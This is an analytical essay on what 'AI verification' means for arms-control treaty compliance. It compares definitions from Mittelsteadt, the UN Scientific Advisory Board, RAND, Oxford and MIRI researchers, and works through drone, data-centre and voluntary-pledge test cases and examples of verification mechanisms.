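# Defining AI verification and AI verification mechanisms for treaty compliance

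## Verification in arms control

In arms control, verification means checking whether states are complying with an agreement on weapons or armed forces. Governments have done this for decades with nuclear missiles, chemical plants, tanks and nuclear tests. AI verification applies the same process to artificial intelligence. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses the term to mean determining whether countries' AI and AI systems comply with treaty obligations. The report takes its general concept of verification from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR).

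UNIDIR defines verification as the "collection, collation and analysis of information" to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. The wording predates UNIDIR's use of it. Mittelsteadt cites an article by Ola Dahlman, a specialist in nuclear-test-ban verification, in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010), and Dahlman credits a panel of government experts whose report appeared in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008). The panel's sixteen members included experts from the United States, Russia and China, and they needed three sessions in 2006 and months of further consultation to agree on a text, so the definition has some diplomatic weight. It is also broad. The experts counted decisions of bodies such as the UN Security Council as a source of obligations alongside treaties, and their wording does not limit verification to objects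 that a satellite can photograph.

### The four steps in a missile count

Suppose a treaty allows two states 100 long-range missiles each. One, the inspecting state, wants to know whether the other, the inspected state, is within the limit.

Verifiers start by collecting the inspected state's own list of bases and missiles, satellite photographs, and notes from inspectors who have visited. Treaties have made this information easier to collect. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), by UNIDIR and the London verification research centre VERTIC, explains that the START agreements on strategic nuclear weapons required the United States and Russia to open the roofs of their missile silos for a set time at the other's request, so that the other country could use satellites to count what was inside.

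Collation means putting the material in order. Photographs of one base on Monday and another on Friday may show the same missile twice, and a missile on the road between the bases may appear in neither. Analysts therefore line up the sightings by place, date and type and compare them with the list. The next step is analysis, which means interpreting the ordered material. If the count comes to 103, the three extra objects could be missiles above the limit, training dummies, old missiles awaiting destruction, or errors in the collation.

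The last step is to judge compliance, which the count of 103 does not settle on its own. Officials have to decide how the treaty's counting rule applies to a half-dismantled missile, how far they trust the photographs, and whether an excess of three is a clerical error or a breach.

The wording of a treaty's rules affects how much of this work is necessary. If each permitted missile must carry a unique tag that nobody can copy, inspectors can check a random sample instead of counting every missile in the country, because any untagged missile is a violation. A total ban is simpler still to verify, because a single missile anywhere violates it. UNIDIR and VERTIC report that this encouraged the negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, the INF Treaty, to ban the missiles entirely instead of allowing each side a small number.

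### Monitoring, verification, findings and enforcement

Verification is the whole process of collecting information, analysing it and judging whether parties are complying with a treaty. Monitoring is only the collection and analysis, such as using seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. People often use the two words as if they were interchangeable.

Usage varies slightly. A United Nations document that draws on UNIDIR's 2023 lexicon of space security treats technical analysis as a separate phase between monitoring and judgement. Dahlman, in his article for UNIDIR, noted that "verification" often means the political process in which a state reaches an overall assessment of the others, and he called the technical and procedural means its "tools". In both accounts, the judgement comes last and is partly political.

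International organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can run inspections and report what they find, but according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs volume, the states that are party to the treaty are ultimately responsible for assessing compliance. Two governments can reach different conclusions from the same inspection report.

A political finding of breach is a further step, which a government may choose not to take even if it is privately convinced that a treaty partner is cheating, perhaps to protect an intelligence source. A finding makes the conclusion official, usually in a body that the treaty sets up, such as the Executive Council under the Chemical Weapons Convention or the IAEA's Board of Governors for nuclear safeguards. A treaty between two states normally has only a joint commission, which can deadlock if they disagree. UNIDIR's *Verification*,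 a short reference entry, includes in verification the means to "inform or trigger a compliance process", which suggests that the compliance process is separate and follows verification. In practice the two are hard to separate, as UNIDIR and VERTIC concede, because inspectors may take the same samples on a routine visit as they do when investigating an accusation.

Enforcement is what other states then do about the breach. They can protest, cut off technical assistance, impose sanctions or take the case to the Security Council, which can authorise force. The UN panel pointed out that some states break rules because they misunderstand them, and that advice may be enough to bring these states back into compliance. For deliberate violators, the panel wanted clear and assured consequences, because verification would not deter them otherwise.

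Evidence of a violation does not always lead to enforcement, and a treaty can have a complaint procedure without a verification regime. In 1993 the United States showed the Security Council satellite images to support its allegation that North Korea was violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Despite this evidence, the Council ultimately did not act on the violation. The two Koreas, Japan and the United States dealt with it in their own arrangement, with the IAEA responsible for verifying it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification regime, but any party that believes another is in breach may complain to the Security Council. Such a complaint would have to rest on whatever evidence the accusing state had gathered itself.

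### Declarations, inspections and national technical means

A declaration is a state's own account of how many treaty-limited items it has, where they are, and their type and condition. States usually make a baseline declaration when a treaty enters into force and update it afterwards. If a state declares 35,000 troops and has promised to cut them by 10 per cent a year for five years, each later declaration should show the cut. Taken alone, a declaration is only a claim, but it commits the inspected state to an account that others can check, and a false entry creates a discrepancy between that account and the facts.

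Dahlman distinguished between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete, a distinction that matters a good deal for AI. Inspectors can check correctness fairly easily by visiting the listed sites to see whether the material is there. Completeness is far harder to check because they must rule out unlisted sites. The IAEA learned this from Iraq's clandestine nuclear weapons programme and from undeclared nuclear material in North Korea. Its standard agreements gave inspectors routine access only to specific points in declared facilities. The Additional Protocols, which some 100 states had concluded by 2010, widened that access to any place on a nuclear site and to other locations where nuclear material might be present.

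On-site inspections send people to a site for a limited time. Routine inspections follow a schedule that the host knows in advance. A short-notice visit gives the host less time to hide things, without accusing it of anything. Another party can request a challenge inspection if it suspects a violation, but governments are reluctant to do so because the request implies an accusation. By 2010, no state had requested one under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although some had voiced concerns about violations. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an inspection would need 30 of the 51 votes in the Executive Council.

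Hosts also worry that inspectors will see more than they came to inspect. Negotiators address this with "managed access", which lets the host cover unrelated equipment, open only designated areas or switch off certain computers during the visit. Switching off computers makes sense only if they are irrelevant to the inspection, but under a treaty on AI, inspectors may need to examine those computers.

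National technical means are a state's own instruments for monitoring other states, such as satellites, high-altitude aircraft, ground stations and signals interception. UNIDIR and VERTIC also call the phrase a euphemism for every source a state has, including its intelligence services, and negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Some treaties forbid the parties to interfere with these means. Their main advantage is that the inspecting state doesn't need permission to enter a site. However, few states own good ones, and a state that publishes what its satellites recorded also reveals their capabilities to its rivals.

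Verification methods work best when their results are checked against each other. If a satellite image shows an undeclared building, for example, the inspecting state can ask about it and follow up with an inspection if the answer is unconvincing. A state that wants to cheat has to keep its violation hidden from all of the methods at once.

### Two other uses of the word

In computer science, verification means analysing whether software behaves as expected, a sense Mittelsteadt explicitly sets aside. Engineers might show that a drone's software does exactly what its specification demands, even though the specification lets the software choose targets and fire in violation of a treaty. Conversely, a drone with badly written navigation software may crash without breaching any rule on who decides to shoot. An inspector may well use the engineers' techniques for reading code, but would be checking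 whether the drone complies with the treaty, not whether it meets its specification.

AI can also help to verify agreements that have nothing to do with AI. For example, a program could search thousands of satellite photographs for signs of new missile silos. As early as 2010, Dahlman expected data-mining techniques to greatly improve how states and international organisations use verification data. This differs from AI verification, in which inspectors examine the AI itself or what it controls, though they could use one AI to examine another.

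### Where matters stood at the end of November 2026

The most developed talks on a relevant rule concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted the CCW in 1980, and it has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a lethal autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without human intervention. Not all such weapons use AI, so a rule on autonomous weapons and a rule on AI would only partly overlap.

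The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. It gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reported. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", and that a majority wanted a binding agreement, which the United States and Russia opposed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, which 163 states had called for in a UN committee the month before. The decision creates no new restrictions for now, as NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks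 extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out.

No treaty in force appears to contain verification provisions written specifically for AI, though a little-noticed agreement may include some. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the obvious place for them, but it has no protocol on autonomous weapons. The convention was already weak on compliance. When UNIDIR and VERTIC surveyed the major multilateral arms treaties in 2003, they listed no provisions in it for enforcement or for settling disputes. If the experts want states to be able to check each other's compliance with a rule, they will probably have to write the procedures for doing so too.

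The United States and China have taken a separate, looser approach. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet next by November, and a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel can prevent misunderstandings, but it does not let either side verify what the other says.

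It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, carried remarks by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He described the dialogue as established, but said the two countries were still setting up the channel and that he expected exchanges on testing advanced models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and AI came up, but this does not show that the dialogue held a formal session.

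The agreement Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen comes closer to a rule that someone might want to verify, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The UN panel had warned that the ability to detect non-compliance depends partly on how precisely the parties word an obligation. Bessent described the understanding in two ways in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said first that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and second that no major military operation should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target in a border skirmish would violate the first version but might well satisfy the second. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control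 AI In Military Situations* (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", which also leaves unclear whether such a drone would comply.

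## What "AI verification" means: the 2021 definition and its rivals

In February 2021, Mittelsteadt defined AI verification as "the processes of determining whether countries' AI and AI systems comply with ...". Few people had then proposed practical ways to check compliance with a rule on AI, and he was thinking mainly of military drones. Most researchers who have defined the term since then had in mind data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run large AI models. Their wording differs from his, which affects whether verification covers a company's chatbot, a rented computer or a voluntary promise.

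### "Processes of determining"

Mittelsteadt wrote "processes" in his introduction and "process" in his executive summary, apparently meaning the same thing. The plural suits his proposals better. He describes inspections of a drone's subsystems, followed by methods for checking that nobody has changed the software after the inspectors leave, so verifying a single drone could take several procedures and go on for years. He defines the tools separately from verification, as AI verification mechanisms.

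*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification much more loosely, as "any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance with an agreement". They note that this includes activities that others call reporting or monitoring. A government that reads a rival's declaration and finds it plausible is therefore verifying, as is one that counts the rival's data centres by satellite without asking permission. The drawback is that a treaty requiring only an annual self-report would count as having verification. Harack and colleagues say they chose the word to emphasise more robust processes, but their definition also covers weak ones.

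The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief from 2025, describes verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party" rather than as a process. An ability can exist without anyone using it. If two governments installed tamper-proof meters in each other's data centres, they would have verification in the board's sense as soon as the meters worked, but in Mittelsteadt's sense only when somebody compared the readings with an obligation. "Attest" also means vouching for something to others, so the board seems to have in mind a result that third parties can rely on, whereas one government could "determine" that another is cheating and keep the conclusion to itself. The brief gives the views of independent scientists and says they are not necessarily the UN's, so it lacks the diplomatic weight of the definition that the UN's panel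 of government experts agreed on.

Mittelsteadt doesn't expect a definite yes or no every time, although the word "determining" suggests one. He assumes that a state with enough will and money can find ways to deceive inspectors. He takes his goal from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who asked only that verifiers catch militarily significant violations in time to respond.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) define a verification mechanism as any procedure or tool that gives one party "greater confidence that the other is following the agreed-upon rules", usually because it detects violations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. Their definition covers the tools and not the activity, but it implies that verification can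 succeed by degrees. An inspection that raises a government's estimate of the likelihood of compliance from 60 to 70 per cent has worked, even though nobody has determined whether the other party is complying.

That is a low standard, and diplomatic assurances alone might meet it if the definition did not also mention detecting violations. Scher and Thiergart set a much higher standard for designing mechanisms. They want mechanisms that make violations orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, though they accept that weaker measures can help in combination.

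### "Countries' AI and AI systems"

Mittelsteadt doesn't say whether a country's AI includes only what the state owns or everything under its jurisdiction. An army's drone counts on either reading. A model that a private company trains in California or Hangzhou counts only on the broader one, because it belongs to the company but the government there has the power to regulate it. Elsewhere in his report, Mittelsteadt writes of verifying "an actor's compliance" and includes corporations among the actors that guard their algorithms. This suggests the broader reading but doesn't settle the question.

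*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, avoids the problem by defining verification without mentioning countries, as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules". It borrows terms from computer security, calling the party whose compliance is in question the Prover and the party doing the checking the Verifier. The Prover may be a government or a private institution. Harack and colleagues use the same terms, but their Prover is always a state, because an international agreement needs at least two states. A US regulator's audit of a US company can therefore count as verification under Baker and colleagues' definition but not under Harack and colleagues'.

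Scher and Thiergart focus on agreements between states but think many of their mechanisms would also be useful to a domestic regulator, though some would be excessive. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of their work points out that companies tend to be less adversarial towards their own government than rival states are towards each other, and less willing to break the law.

In Mittelsteadt's report, the two terms in the phrase "AI and AI systems" refer to different things. "AI systems" are machines such as drones, and "AI" means the algorithms inside them. His example is an iPhone, which is not itself an AI but contains one, Siri, along with a lot of ordinary software such as a flashlight app. Inspectors therefore need to find out both whether a machine contains any AI and which of the machine's functions that AI could command.

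Neither term fits a data centre very well. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs, such as those above a set amount of computation, and unauthorised data centres. A new data centre might break such a rule before it is switched on, when it contains no AI. Mittelsteadt's wording could cover it only if "AI systems" included the equipment for making AI, and his own usage gives little support for that.

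Mittelsteadt's definition also describes the AI as complying with the treaty, although treaties bind states. This shorthand is harmless for a drone, because a drone that can fire without a human puts its owner in breach. But a state can break a treaty on AI even when all its AI systems meet the treaty's terms, for example by refusing to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume from such a refusal that the state has something to hide, and that a treaty could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. Harack and colleagues also consider agreements in which one state promises another AI chips or research results. A state that never delivers them breaks the agreement, whatever its AI systems do. Harack and colleagues' phrase "each other's compliance" covers all these cases, whereas Mittelsteadt's wording covers them only if read generously.

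### "Comply with treaty obligations"

Verification, as Mittelsteadt defines it, compares facts with a rule, so an AI's quality or safety matters only if a treaty sets requirements for them. He mentions other possible approaches to regulation, such as demonstrations that a system is safe or rules on how thoroughly developers must test it, but excludes them from his report's scope. His definition would still cover them if a treaty adopted them. The definition is broader than the work he based on it, which deals only with whether a machine contains AI and what that AI could control.

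Harack and colleagues restrict their analysis to agreements where compliance or non-compliance would produce evidence that the other side could, at least in theory, learn of. This excludes promises about beliefs or motives, such as a promise never to harbour aggressive intentions, although they think such declarations can help to maintain norms. They also exclude agreements that anyone can check at a glance, such as a promise to publish a model or to send money to a particular account. They do include cases where a party appears to comply but may be hiding a deception, such as sending a shipment of chips that it has secretly modified to serve its own purposes.

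The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief defines verification for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, as the ability to attest to "a wide range of relevant claims" about how people develop and use AI systems. Under this definition, verification means checking whether claims are true rather than comparing facts with a rule. The brief's examples include the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, evaluation results, how a model is used once it is running, and the amount of computing power behind it.

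Of these definitions, only the board's requires that verification not compromise the system's security or reveal proprietary information. If inspectors settled a question by copying a company's source code, that would not qualify as verification under the board's definition. Mittelsteadt could still call it verification, though he would doubt that any state would agree to the copying.

Mittelsteadt added the word "treaty" himself. The UNIDIR definition he quotes refers only to a party's "obligations", and the experts behind that wording counted Security Council decisions among these. His version excludes those decisions, along with national laws, political declarations and corporate pledges. It is still broader than it looks, because the treaty doesn't have to mention AI. Parties to treaties on the law of war must distinguish civilians from combatants regardless of what aims their weapons,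 so the definition would seem to cover checks on whether an AI-guided missile can make that distinction. That would be far harder to check than which subsystem sends the command to fire.

The later definitions all relax the requirement. Harack and colleagues require "an agreement" and say that states could in theory verify some tacit ones. Baker and colleagues require agreed rules, as do Scher and Thiergart. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, refers to "shared AI safety commitments". These four definitions require at least two sides to have accepted something, but not to have ratified it. The UN board's definition doesn't require a second side to accept anything, because it covers claims, which anyone can make.

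### Where the language of claims comes from

The idea of verifying claims about AI began as a response to corporate ethics statements, not as a way to check treaty compliance. By the late 2010s many AI companies had published non-binding principles that outsiders could not check, and critics accused them of "ethics washing". In April 2019 a group of researchers met in San Francisco to discuss trust in AI development. Brundage, Avin and colleagues narrowed the subject of the resulting report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), from trust to verifiable claims while writing it, partly because reviewers thought they were overreaching.

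Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. A statement is falsifiable if some possible evidence would show it to be wrong. Their examples of what developers say include that the cloud services running their AI are secure, that they will work with qualified third parties to assess the risks of publishing a system, and that they will act in line with society's interests. An auditor could test the promise about third parties by asking for their names and the minutes of the meetings. It is hard to think of a document that would refute the promise about society's interests, and Brundage and colleagues complain that claims about AI are often too vague to assess.

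The 2020 report's model was safety engineering. Before a nuclear power plant can operate, a regulator may demand a documented case that it is safe. The case consists of a main claim, the evidence for it and arguments connecting the two. Anyone with an interest can read the case and challenge it. In the 2020 report, the challengers are users, regulators, academics and rival developers, none of whom needs a treaty to do this.

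Brundage and colleagues treated arms control in an appendix, as a special case of regulation in which no higher authority can force the parties to comply. They expected verification to be at least as hard there as in civilian life, and perhaps harder, because the parties are adversaries. They also observed that code and data are very easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and track, and this observation shaped much of the later work. They presented it as exploratory and warned of major practical obstacles. In their summary, they also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

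Mittelsteadt's report came out ten months after Brundage's 2020 report, from a centre where several of Brundage's co-authors worked, but he followed UNIDIR and wrote about obligations rather than claims. The UN board's brief, which cites the 2020 report, refers to claims again.

These definitions are less opposed than the word "rivals" suggests. Miles Brundage also co-wrote the Oxford report and the RAND paper, and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Oxford report. Both took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN brief, as did Ben Harack, Robert Trager and Mauricio Baker. The four later definitions therefore come from a small group of people who read each other's work and collaborate, and their differences probably owe more to audience and scope than to doctrine. For the same reason, their agreement on a point doesn't amount to four independent endorsements of it.

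The table sets out the choices that each definition makes.

| Definition | Object checked | Who checks | Standard of success | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelsteadt | Countries' AI and the machines that carry it | Unspecified; his proposals use third-party inspectors | A determination of compliance, though not an infallible one | A treaty |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Claims about the development and use of frontier AI | Any party able to attest | An attested claim, with no loss of security or secrets | None required |
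| Harack and colleagues | A state's compliance | Other member states or an international institution | An assessment of compliance | An agreement between at least two states |
| Baker and colleagues | Whether parties, public or private, follow rules | A government body or a third party | A check that all parties are following the rules | Agreed rules, international or domestic |
| Scher and Thiergart | Whether the other party follows rules | The party that wants reassurance | Greater confidence than before | Agreed rules, mainly international |

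### Four test cases

Suppose a private company has trained a large language model in a country whose government has signed a treaty capping the size of training runs. All five definitions can cover an inquiry into whether the training run exceeded the cap, but in different ways. For the UN board, the company has made a claim about its training run and a verifier tests that claim. For Harack and colleagues, the company only holds evidence about the government's compliance. Baker and colleagues can treat either the company or the government as the Prover, because a government that joins an agreement can restrict the companies on its territory. Scher and Thiergart's "other party" would be the government. Under Mittelsteadt's definition, the model counts only if "countries' AI" includes private AI under a country's jurisdiction. He would need that reading anyway to make sense of a treaty on an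 industry that private companies dominate.

If the cap is set by national law instead of a treaty, Mittelsteadt's definition and that of Harack and colleagues no longer apply, but Baker and colleagues' still does. Scher and Thiergart's mechanisms would also work for a national regulator, but their definition fits less well because a company has not usually agreed to the laws that bind it. If there is no rule, only the UN board's definition still fits.

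In the next case, a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. An army in another country downloads them, trains the model a little further on its own data, and installs it in a drone to choose targets. If that country has joined a treaty reserving such decisions for humans, Mittelsteadt's definition and the definitions based on agreements all cover the case, because the drone is the country's AI system wherever the weights came from. If the country has stayed out of the treaty, none of these definitions helps, since the army has no obligation to break. The company's own government might have an obligation, but only if the treaty restricts the release of weights.

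The claims-based definition is hard to apply to this case because it isn't clear who is making the claim. The original developer can describe how it trained the model but doesn't know what strangers did with it afterwards. The army could claim that it uses the model only for logistics, and the UN board lists military use among the things verifiers might check. But if the army makes no claim, verifiers have nothing to test.

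A definition may also cover systems that no one can check in practice. Harack and colleagues note that creating the largest models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, while making small changes to an open model may take consumer hardware and a few thousand dollars. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, which would miss this army. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on frontier models and set autonomous weapons aside. Their definitions would cover the drone, but the verification methods they describe would not find it, whereas Mittelsteadt's methods were designed for it.

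A company based in one state could rent chips in a data centre in a second state and train a model there that is larger than a treaty allows. The training run would break the rule, although no chips were smuggled and the data centre may be fully authorised. The UN board's brief mentions renting as a workaround that can defeat checks based on the location or shipment of hardware, because the chips never leave the place where inspectors expect to find them.

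The possessive in Mittelsteadt's definition is ambiguous here. The model could be the tenant's country's AI or the host country's, and the definition doesn't specify which government is responsible for it, so a treaty would have to. The claims-based definition fits this case better, since the company offering the chips can attest to what its customer is doing. The UN board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the owner of the chips would confirm the notification before providing access.

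Baker and colleagues' definition also covers the run, because it concerns only whether the parties are following the rules, but the parties still have to work out who is to blame. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, because they are likely to notice them sooner than an international inspectorate would. If a cloud company doesn't report a violation it should have noticed, its silence suggests complicity. This approach works only if the host country has joined the agreement. If it has not, the definitions of Harack and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart still cover the tenant's government, provided the rules hold it responsible for what its companies do abroad, but most of the evidence is in a country that has not agreed to give anyone access.

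Finally, some pledges are voluntary, such as the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military AI. As far as anyone has reported, it is not a treaty, so Mittelsteadt's definition excludes it. Harack and colleagues' definition includes it because two states have agreed to something. Definitions that refer to agreed rules also include it, provided the two governments can say what the rule is.

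Suppose a developer announces, on its own initiative, that it will run a particular safety test before each release. This pledge involves no other party and no agreement, so Harack and colleagues' definition doesn't apply. The definitions from Baker and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart apply only if "agreed" can describe a rule that a developer set for itself, which stretches the word. The UN board's definition clearly covers the pledge. The board's brief gives compliance with developers' voluntarily declared safety protocols as an example of something verifiers could check now or in the near future.

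### Obligations or claims

The main choice is between tying verification to an obligation, as Mittelsteadt does, and tying it to a claim, as the UN board does. The case for claims is largely that a definition tied to obligations applies only once a treaty exists, which is too late. States may never conclude a treaty on AI unless they know in advance that they could check compliance with it. Harack and colleagues argue that governments often refuse to bind themselves unless their rivals are bound as well, so whether they reach an agreement can depend on whether it can be verified. They give the example of the late Cold War, when new ways to verify missiles widened the options for arms control and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. Scher and Thiergart add that most of the mechanisms they discuss would need years of research before anyone could use them.

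Claims are also useful to a party that wants to show good faith. A developer may cut corners on safety if it fears that a rival is doing so. Brundage and colleagues thought verifiable claims could give both developers a reason not to, and the same reasoning applies to rival armies.

When verification only checks claims, whoever makes the claims chooses what gets checked. Suppose a company says it trained its latest model on 20,000 chips in a single building, and a verifier confirms this. If a treaty limits total computation, the confirmation doesn't show whether the company carried out a second, larger run somewhere else. If no rule concerns the number of chips or their location, the confirmed facts aren't needed to judge compliance. A developer could look open by having many such claims confirmed, even if nobody has examined the matters that worry other governments.

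Baker and colleagues warn of declarations that are honest but non-compliant. For example, a developer might accurately report that it has deployed a model, hoping the verifier won't notice that the deployment lacked a required approval. The verifier would find no false statements, but could catch the breach by starting from the obligation and asking for the approval.

The argument from timing is also weaker than it first appears. Engineers can build a tamper-proof meter, try to break it and publish the results without deciding whether any state has complied with anything. This research into mechanisms can go ahead as easily under Mittelsteadt's definition as under the UN board's. His definition only rules out calling the result "verification", which makes some sense, because to a diplomat the word suggests that a state has met an obligation to others.

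For arms control, the obligation seems a better starting point than the claim, with verifiers testing claims in order to check the obligation. In MIRI's example, states ban large training runs, and a data center operator may claim to use its chips only for inference, which means running existing models. Verifiers would test that claim with the methods that the claims literature describes, but it is worth testing only because of the ban. Shih and colleagues also move from shared commitments and governance goals to "concrete, checkable claims". There is a good argument for replacing "treaty" with "agreement" in Mittelsteadt's definition, as Harack and colleagues in effect do, so that it covers understandings like the one reached in Shenzhen, but dropping the obligation altogether would lose more than it gained.

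### A technical rule and its purpose

None of the five definitions covers whether a rule achieves its purpose. Governments want to prevent an outcome, such as a model helping terrorists build a weapon. Inspectors can't measure that directly, so negotiators write a rule about something measurable, and verification tests compliance with that rule. According to Baker and colleagues, verifiers may be able to firmly establish that a developer trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, or that the model scored below a certain mark on a test of dangerous abilities, but showing that the limit addresses the original concern takes a separate analysis.

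The limit on training illustrates the problem. Scher and Thiergart use the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger because larger runs currently tend to produce more capable models, and nobody can reliably classify AI development as safe or dangerous. They would prefer an agreement that required developers to justify the safety of each frontier project, but they think researchers understand AI safety too poorly to specify what that would involve.

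Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations because the parties believe that models above that size are dangerous. A few years later, better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with a tenth of the computation. A run of 10²⁵ operations now produces the model that the parties feared, and inspectors can correctly report full compliance.

A rule on military AI can also fail to achieve its purpose. Baker and colleagues consider a restriction on frontier models specialised for military purposes, which a treaty might express as a limit on the use of weapons data in training. They point out that small models, which the rule wouldn't affect, may be good enough for many narrow military tasks. Mittelsteadt's example of a critical function, the decision to use force, raises a similar problem. An inspector can trace the command to fire back to a human operator and certify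 that the AI cannot give it. But if the operator approves every target within two seconds of the AI suggesting it, the drone meets the rule without providing the human judgement that the rule's supporters wanted.

Even a direct test of a model's abilities gives only a measurable substitute for the abilities that worry governments, and MIRI reports that as of 2026 AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators could learn to test them. Baker and colleagues stress that having good tests and verifying their results are separate problems. Verifiers with a perfect set of tests might still be unable to run it without exposing the developer's secrets, or might not know about a hidden model that should be tested.

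A harmless system can also break the rule. If a hospital trained a diagnostic model with slightly more computation than the cap allowed, it would be in breach, and under Mittelsteadt's definition verifiers would have to find it non-compliant. Where a precise rule is impossible, Baker and colleagues recommend setting conservative limits and reassessing them periodically as understanding improves, with technical experts, policymakers and the people affected taking part.

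## What makes something an AI verification mechanism

Mittelsteadt's report defines AI verification mechanisms as tools that "ensure regulatory compliance by discouraging or detecting" either "the illicit use of AI by a system" or "illicit AI control over a system".

Illicit use means that AI is present or running in a system where a treaty forbids it. Illicit control means that an AI can command something that the treaty reserves for humans or for conventional software, even if it has never given the command. Neither term covers AI that the treaty permits. For example, if the treaty allows AI navigation, an inspector who finds AI steering a drone has not found illicit use or control.

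The two violations often occur together, but either can occur alone. A surveillance drone might carry a forbidden image-recognition program that controls nothing. Another drone might have no AI on board and take its firing commands by radio from an AI in a ground station. Mittelsteadt allows for the second case when he says inspectors must also check that a subsystem is cut off from any external AI.

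Suppose a treaty bans all AI from small surveillance drones. On armed drones it permits AI for navigation and targeting, but only a human may give the command to fire. The definition's four combinations would then look like this:

| | Illicit use of AI by a system | Illicit AI control over a system |
|---|---|---|
| **Discouraging** | A device on a surveillance drone regularly transmits a code calculated from its software. The owner knows that installing AI would change the code. | Inspectors keep a record of an armed drone's weapons software and may come back. The owner knows that they could discover any rerouting of the command to fire. |
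| **Detecting** | An inspector opens a surveillance drone and finds AI software running on one of its chips. | An inspector traces the command to fire on an armed drone and finds that the targeting AI can send it. |

A single tool can fit all four cells. Electronic devices give off faint radiation when they run code, and Mittelsteadt suggests equipping drones with a sensor that learns the normal pattern and alerts inspectors when it changes. A new pattern might come from AI in a drone that should have none, or from a change that lets the targeting AI fire. An owner who knows about the sensor has a reason to avoid both. But the sensor wouldn't show which had happened, or whether the cause was just a harmless software update, so inspectors would have to examine the drone again.

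The rows of the table therefore describe the same equipment. The same sensor discourages a violation while the owner is deciding whether to cheat, and detects it if the owner goes ahead.

### "Ensure" and "discouraging"

Discouraging and detecting violations does not ensure compliance. A determined government may accept the risk of discovery, and an inspector can detect a violation only after the state has broken the rule. The drone remains in breach until somebody removes the AI, which depends on what governments do next. Mittelsteadt recognized this, writing that techniques for protecting software against tampering "deter and detect rather than outright stop" it, and that even a mechanism that fails to catch violations in time can reduce harm. It would have been more accurate for him to say that his tools "help to achieve" compliance than that they "ensure" it.

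"Discouraging" is too broad because it also covers economic sanctions and clauses that make violators pay compensation, neither of which shows whether a state is complying. Mittelsteadt means something narrower, because he describes discouragement as leaving a potential cheat uncertain about the likelihood of discovery. On that reading, verification mechanisms include a camera that might record a violation but exclude sanctions.

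*Verification methods for international AI agreements* uses a narrower definition than Mittelsteadt's. It covers only methods that "could directly be used to detect defection or non-compliance", so discouraging cheating is not enough, and it assumes that one party is trying to hide something. If inspectors attach an empty box to a drone and tell the owner that it contains a sensor, the box might discourage cheating for years. Mittelsteadt's definition could therefore include the box, but the narrower definition excludes it because it cannot detect anything.

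The narrower definition handles the empty box better, because verification means gathering information and an empty box gives inspectors none. However, it would undervalue a real sensor that catches only one violation in three but discourages most owners from attempting one. It seems best to keep discouragement in the definition but count it only for tools that actually raise the risk of discovery.

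### The gap between the two 2021 definitions

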